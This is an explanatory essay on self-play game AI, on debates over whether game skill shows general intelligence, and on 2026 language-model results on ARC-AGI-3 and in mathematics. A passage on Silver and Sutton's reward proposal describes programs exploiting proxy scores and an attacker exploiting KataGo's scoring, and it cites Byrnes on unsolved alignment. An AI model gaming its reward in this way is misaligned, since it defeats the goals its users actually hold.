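Here r is the ordinary reward, π(a) is the probability with which the player chose action a, and π_ref(a) is the probability under a reference strategy. The marked symbols in the last term refer to the opponent, and η sets the strength of the effect. A player loses a little reward by choosing an action more often than the reference does, which pulls both players towards the reference strongly enough for learning to settle. The strategies they settle on become the new references, and the process repeats.

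The table applies this to matching pennies with η = 0.2. Perolat and colleagues give the starting point and the first round, and the other two rounds follow from the same formula.

| | Anna's chance of heads | Ben's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website in April 2022 and reached third place there, behind two people. It used no human games and no search, although its designers added filters that removed very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. Sokota and colleagues say that the best humans remained stronger, while The Decoder wrote that DeepNash "reliably beats human professionals".

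The 2025 program Ataraxos was the first to change that. Sokota and colleagues also penalised departures from a reference strategy, which chose a piece at random and then one of its moves at random. They started training with a large penalty and large adjustments to the network, then reduced both together. The large adjustments gave quick early progress, and the penalty damped the cycling.

They also found a practical way to search. Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

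1. A separate network, trained on Ataraxos's own games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces and produces a sample of possible arrangements.
2. Ataraxos tries each candidate move in these arrangements and plays on for up to 40 ply, choosing the moves for both sides with its own network.
3. It averages the values of the resulting positions, makes the better moves more likely and picks one at random from the new probabilities.

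In a 20-game series, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. If the players were equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in about one series in 3,900. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. This makes the result more convincing than Deep Blue's six games, although one person looking for weaknesses is a much milder test than the attackers researchers trained against KataGo.

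Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash needed. It cost a few thousand dollars to train, about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost. It used no human games but needed a simulator that could update about ten million boards a second. Sokota and colleagues expect the approach to help with other strategic problems if someone can build a fast, accurate simulator for them.

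Hidden information doesn't always require special measures against cycling. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play to train a program for an online strategy game that hides part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It played best with a running average of its network's weights from different points in training, which may have helped reduce any cycling.

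### Several players who need to cooperate

Diplomacy has seven players, each trying to control a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map. All players reveal their moves at the same time. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, but the order is wasted if that player does not attack. Players therefore gain by cooperating, even though only one can win outright.

Even the goal is less definite than in chess, because many games end without an outright winner and people have to decide how to divide the points. One common system divides them in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres, so three players who finish with 16, 10 and 8 centres get 61%, 24% and 15%.

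Self-play loses its guarantee in such a game. Driving on the left or the right can work, but a program practising with copies of itself might settle on one side and then do badly among people who had settled on the other. DORA, an earlier program that learned without human games, had this difficulty in Diplomacy. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it did well among copies of itself and badly among players that behaved like people.

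Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, brought human games back for their program, Diplodocus. They first trained a network to imitate people, then made Diplodocus look for a strategy π with a high value of

expected score − λ × D(π, τ).

D measures how far π is from the imitation strategy τ. A large λ keeps play close to human habits, while a small one gives more weight to winning. When planning, Diplodocus modelled players with a range of λ values but chose its own moves with a low one. It could then predict human conventions without copying every human mistake.

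AlphaGo used human games only to get started, then improved by self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues found that in Diplomacy, a program that started from human play still drifted away from human conventions, so they had to keep Diplodocus close to the human strategy throughout training.

Two versions of Diplodocus, a program that plays Diplomacy without messages between players, competed in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one version of the program and six anonymous people. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games.

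The players in this tournament could not talk to one another, whereas in ordinary Diplomacy they negotiate before every turn. Self-play helps even less with negotiation, because two copies of a program could invent a code that worked perfectly between them but would almost certainly not invent English.

### A proof checker in place of a win

AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, applies AlphaZero's learning method to mathematical proofs, where there is no opponent. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a step in the proof, and the program succeeds when Lean accepts the result. The program trains on the proofs that pass the check, which helps it with harder problems.

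The proof checker can replace a game's referee, but it doesn't provide suitable practice as an opponent does. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. This eventually gave AlphaProof some 80 million formal problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). A bad translation did little harm in training, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For particularly hard problems, AlphaProof generated variations and practised on them.

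At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, but neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

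People supplied more for AlphaProof than for AlphaZero. AlphaProof began with a language model trained on human writing, its practice problems came from people, and experts translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. The translation required care because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. AlphaProof's designers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia (2025), though general-purpose models have since gone far beyond Olympiad mathematics.

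### Learning from experience outside games

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks the same approach can work much more widely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that programs cannot get far beyond people by imitating them, and that good human data will soon run out. A program that learns from its own actions produces new data, which gets better as the program does. AlphaProof, one of their main examples, started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

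Silver and Sutton also object to training language models on people's ratings of their answers, as developers often do. A rater usually judges advice before anybody has tried it, and will not reward a good idea he or she fails to recognise. They would instead reward programs for measured consequences. A language tutor's reward could be its student's exam results, and a program that designs materials could be rewarded for their tensile strength.

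"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, concedes that programs like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones with many "seemingly ill-defined rewards". It proposes a second neural network that would choose and combine measurements into a reward suited to the user's request. If the user wanted to get fitter, the network might base the reward on changes in heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward.

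The main thing most real goals lack is a reliable score. In chess, checkmate is the goal itself, whereas heart rate is only a sign of fitness, and a drug can lower it without making anyone fitter. A student can learn to pass a Spanish exam without being able to hold a conversation. The better a program is at raising its score, the more likely it is to find such shortcuts. Even Go's computer scoring rules allowed one. The first attacker trained against KataGo won by leaving stones on the board that human players would have removed as dead.

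Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make them follow human instructions or care about human welfare. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he points out that programmers have to write rewards in code, not in ordinary language. Silver and Sutton's second network is meant to turn ordinary language into rewards, but they say only that it may work. A learned reward can also be wrong in the same way as a learned evaluation function. KataGo's network misjudged rings of stones, and the attacker found that error because its training rewarded it for beating KataGo.

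Feedback from users should catch some of these errors. Silver and Sutton distinguish between asking an expert to approve a cake recipe and asking someone who has eaten the cake whether it was good. The second is clearly the better test. It works well for cakes because the result is known within hours and a bad cake does little harm, but a patient may not discover for years that a treatment was a mistake.

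Slow results also limit practice. Silver and Sutton describe a program that tries to reduce global warming and gets its reward from measurements of carbon dioxide. It could not try a policy millions of times or return the atmosphere to its earlier state after a bad one. Silver and Sutton suggest that such programs could plan with a learned model of the world, as MuZero does. But MuZero had billions of frames to learn from for each Atari game, and even there its model seems to have been too inaccurate for longer searches to help.

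## Whether skill at a game is evidence of general intelligence

AlphaZero's training method was general, but each network it produced could play only one game. Another chess network played poorly at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, which suggests that a network's skill can be narrow even within a game.

A general system would be a single program that could handle many kinds of task, including some nobody had prepared it for. AlphaZero's success at chess, shogi and Go is good evidence that its method works for board games of this type, but not that any one of its networks could learn something else. Treating skill at a game as a sign of general intelligence means assuming that only a generally intelligent player could be that good at it.

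### The belief that chess required general intelligence

It was natural to assume that skill at chess showed general intelligence before computers played well, because every strong player was a person who could also cook, argue and read a map. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, relied on this assumption in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat anyone in the world. A program that strong would have general intelligence, he thought, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

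Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, returned to this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov in 1996. Although Kasparov had won, Davis considered the prediction thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone, yet it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or answer "What is checkmate?" Davis wrote that the machine knew astonishingly little about chess. That is too strong, since its evaluation function had about 6,400 features by then, but Deep Blue could use them only to choose a move.

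Davis still thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where Deep Blue was weak and steering towards those weaknesses, and Deep Blue could not do this. It won the rematch a year later still lacking that ability, which showed that a machine can beat the world champion without it. Davis had allowed for this, and argued that a reasoner who can step back would still be far more adaptable in general, which may be true.

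Hofstadter told The New York Times in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought but now realised that it did not. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In a later interview excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said that Deep Blue's play revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

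Hofstadter had a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence once a machine had passed it, though people often complain when critics of artificial intelligence do this. Deep Blue's designers had published how it worked, and nothing they described could do anything except play chess.

### Dreyfus and the top of the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had objected much earlier to drawing conclusions from game programs. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) described a pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. His main target was Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the chess program Simon had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

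Dreyfus thought that researchers wrongly imagined intelligence as one continuous scale, on which a program that plays a little chess has made a start towards everything else. He compared them to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon and is pleased to be nearing the top. To replace the scale, he proposed four separate kinds of intelligent activity:

| Kind of activity | Example | Dreyfus's view of the prospects |
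|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Checkers | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess and Go | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | Riddles and ordinary language | Not programmable on a digital computer |

His argument about chess depended on the word "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks and defends it, who is ahead, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is near. Some of those things depend on which pieces are in danger. A program must therefore either use a crude definition and play crudely, or use circular definitions. Human players avoid this problem because they make the idea only as precise as each decision requires.

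Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), in which he pointed out that a chess program had easily beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. His more serious objection was that Dreyfus asked whether computers can play chess, when the useful question is how well a computer of a given size can play. A task beyond the machines of the 1950s might not be beyond a machine with a million times the capacity.

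Papert was right about chess. Deep Blue used the same basic method as Samuel's checkers program but ran much faster, so checkers and chess differed largely in degree. Deep Blue's evaluation function could use imperfect definitions of danger because the search corrected many of the errors.

Go fits Dreyfus's account somewhat better. Faster computers and more hand-written rules did not produce a champion, and DeepMind had to train networks to evaluate positions. Dreyfus even quoted Shannon's suggestion for a computer, similar to a neural network, in which no single component does a simple, easily described job. But he expected this to require a non-digital machine, whereas AlphaGo ran on digital chips.

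Hubert Dreyfus's warning about extrapolation has held up better than his predictions. Simon predicted success at chess along with advances in music, mathematics and psychology, but the eventual success at chess did not bring about the others, and Deep Blue's chess chips could not be used for a task such as translating Russian.

### Skill that practice can buy

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence unless we also know what went into producing it. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, such as a game, by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and the finished program may be unable to do anything else.

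He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula averages the following quantity over a range of tasks:

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

The score is a fraction. The numerator is large when a task differs greatly from anything the system has encountered before, and the denominator counts what the designers built in and how much practice the system had. A system therefore scores high by becoming good at unfamiliar tasks after little preparation.

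AlphaZero does badly by Chollet's measure. It trained on 44 million games of chess, about 600 times as many as the 73,000 a grandmaster would play at ten games a day for 20 years. The comparison slightly favors people, because a child who learns chess already knows a great deal about objects, plans and opponents, and Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge against the learner. It is hard to say how many games of chess that knowledge is equivalent to.

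Chollet's definition is also a choice about what to call intelligence. It suits someone who wants to know how well a system will handle a new task, but someone who only needs the strongest possible chess program can ignore it, because a computer can easily play millions of practice games.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had debated for years whether a single AI project might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it might, because a better basic design could make a system better at almost everything. Hanson expected AI to depend on many specialised parts and on accumulated knowledge, which no single project could assemble quickly.

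Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of that debate. Its designers had left out centuries of human Go knowledge, and it played better as a result. It was simpler than the earlier AlphaGo, and one laboratory had built it without buying components from a large market of other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to playing far better than them.

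Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero "clearly isn't a general AI", and he accepted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he claimed that one can learn something about the speed of progress and the importance of a simple design before general intelligence exists.

Hanson replied that computer science had produced many simple, general tools that far surpass people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data better than anyone, but neither tool brought human-level AI close. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of these tools and doubted it was the last one needed. Software that does many different jobs usually combines simple tools in very complicated ways, and most of the work is managing the complications. He thought the complexity of a broad system such as the human brain would be better evidence than the simplicity of a program for one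 game.

Yudkowsky emphasized that AlphaGo Zero needed three days to surpass the skill at Go that people had taken centuries to develop. In those three days it played 4.9 million games, far more than any person could. Humanity as a whole has played more, since a million people who each played ten games a year would play five million games in one year, with two players per game. Per game, AlphaGo Zero learned much more slowly than a single student, but probably faster than the generations of players whose knowledge the student inherits.

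Hanson had the stronger argument on the narrower question of what AlphaGo Zero showed, because a program that plays one game cannot show whether a simple design would be enough for thousands of unrelated jobs. Yudkowsky nevertheless gave the game programs considerable weight, and said in a later conversation published by Ngo and Yudkowsky that AlphaZero was among the events that had shifted his views a lot. Deciding between the two positions would require evidence from systems that do many things.

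### Language models at the chessboard

A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and the same weights can then answer legal questions, write software and play chess, which the training text covers in game records and books. In August 2025 Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, held a chess tournament for eight large language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, 4–0. Grok repeatedly gave away pieces, including its queen, and either model would have lost easily to any free chess engine.

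This is the reverse of what Hofstadter expected. The programs that can talk about poetry were poor at chess, and those that can beat anyone at it cannot talk. Either finalist could have answered Davis's question about the bishop, but Deep Blue could not. The tournament is too old to show how well the models of late 2026 play, but it shows that a program can have either chess skill or broad ability without the other.

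A general model can also achieve strong play by designing a specialist program. In November 2026 a group that included Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had set the weights of a small Go-playing network directly, without training it. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* cautions that the group's examples were simple and that Astra had probably learned from earlier experiments by people.

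### Games that nobody has practised

Chollet's definition calls for a test on tasks that are new to the system. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, released one in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, a collection of small games made for the purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a million random actions would not complete any level after the introductory one.

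The foundation scores players on whether they solve a game and on how many actions they take, compared with the median for people who completed the level. A program therefore loses points for trying everything, which is roughly what AlphaZero does at the start of its training.

People could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1% in March. The results changed very quickly after that. These are some of the scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*, with each model's score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids:

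| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | OpenAI GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Skill at the grid puzzles was a poor predictor of skill at the games. GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small had largely mastered the puzzles but could do almost nothing in the games, although the same foundation had designed both tests to measure the same kind of ability.

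The highest scores also depend on how the foundation ran the test. In the standard setup, a model keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and can condense a long history. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6.2, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The jump between July and September is probably smaller than it looks for the same reason. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 when run with two additional settings.

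Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the adapted setup is proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet instead ruled out setups made for the test but accepted general settings available to every customer. His rule seems reasonable, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. Even on the standard setup, 70.3% is a large advance on less than 1%.

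ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra wrote down the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned in its own shorthand. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Astra worked out each game's rules by playing, whereas AlphaZero needed its programmers to supply them.

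If general intelligence is the ability to cope with tasks one was not prepared for, this is far better evidence of it than any result in chess or Go. However, the test leaves out part of Chollet's formula, because it counts a model's actions in the new game but not the experience it gained in training. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could weaken the earlier tests by generating millions of similar puzzles and training a model on the solutions. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering correctly without being told what the numbers meant. Keeping the scored games private makes such preparation harder but does not rule it out.

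ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Its games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, so they share some of the conditions that made checkers and Go suitable for learning.

### Results in mathematics

Mathematics offers evidence from outside games. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and for large n a carefully scaled grid has somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, which nobody at OpenAI or elsewhere had managed to do in 80 years. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

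OpenAI announced solutions to several other open problems that summer. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, complained that the company had not said how many problems its model had failed to solve. That number would help readers judge how reliable the model is, but one success is enough to show that a built system can do what its builders cannot.

Marcus also cited the mathematician Terence Tao, who had distinguished in a lecture between solving open problems and building theories. A solved problem resembles a won game in that experts can check it, while the value of a theory becomes clear only as other people find uses for it. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus made much the same complaint that Dreyfus had made about chess, accusing some of the model's admirers of the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that what is true of a part must be true of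 the whole.

### What the new models owe to the game programs

Part of this progress comes from methods that the game programs made famous. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, then improve it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. AlphaGo was trained in the same order, first on human games and then by playing against itself. The newer models also reason at length before answering, which gives them some of the benefit that AlphaGo got from search. Some researchers have worked on both kinds of program, including Noam Brown, who helped build the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus and now works at OpenAI.

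Language models owe only a limited debt to game-playing programs, however. Their breadth comes from human writing, which AlphaZero did not use, and their network design came from research on translation. Reinforcement learning also predates its use in games and has wider applications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research for the model's abilities without saying how much each contributed, so nobody outside the company can quantify reinforcement learning's share.

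As in AlphaProof, the practice stage also works best when answers can be checked reliably. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on what is correct. Games, proofs and much of programming provide such feedback.

The language models are also some of the evidence that Yudkowsky and Hanson lacked. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 repeated the pattern of AlphaGo Zero, in which a simple design with a lot of computing power beat more specialised programs. This time the design worked across many tasks, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But the models depend heavily on accumulated human knowledge, as Hanson expected, and no company is far ahead of the others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 within about a week in November.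 After OpenAI announced its mathematical results, a mathematician at Anthropic reproduced about half of them within a day, using a model already on sale.

### The same models on ordinary work

If success at unfamiliar games showed general intelligence in the full sense, the models should also do well at ordinary professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the best models on benchmarks, and the research group Epoch AI rates it level with Claude Fable 5.2 on its capabilities index. The 30-person team at the company Every tried it on their own coding, writing, design and other work. According to their verdict, quoted by Mowshowitz, nobody on the team loved the model or switched back to it after trying it. They found it a step back for writing. Its default design styles were strong, but it could not vary them, and it stopped too soon on coding projects that it had to build from start to finish.

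These are one team's impressions, not measurements. Some people with hard technical problems liked the model much better. One user said it had finished a mathematics project he had been working on with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months.

Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, was more impressed by its rival, Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how he gave the model a tiny keyboard with light-up keys and asked for a games console. The model read the code of the keyboard's software, worked out how to control the lights and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. Mollick said it was "almost" a general intelligence, by a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer. He said "almost" because it still falls well behind people in important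 parts of many tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on a set of unfamiliar games, but a team that tried it on everyday work did not want to keep using it. One likely reason is that failure is obvious in a game, because a level stays unfinished until the player finds the right moves. In everyday work, a model can write a poor report without any sign that it has failed.
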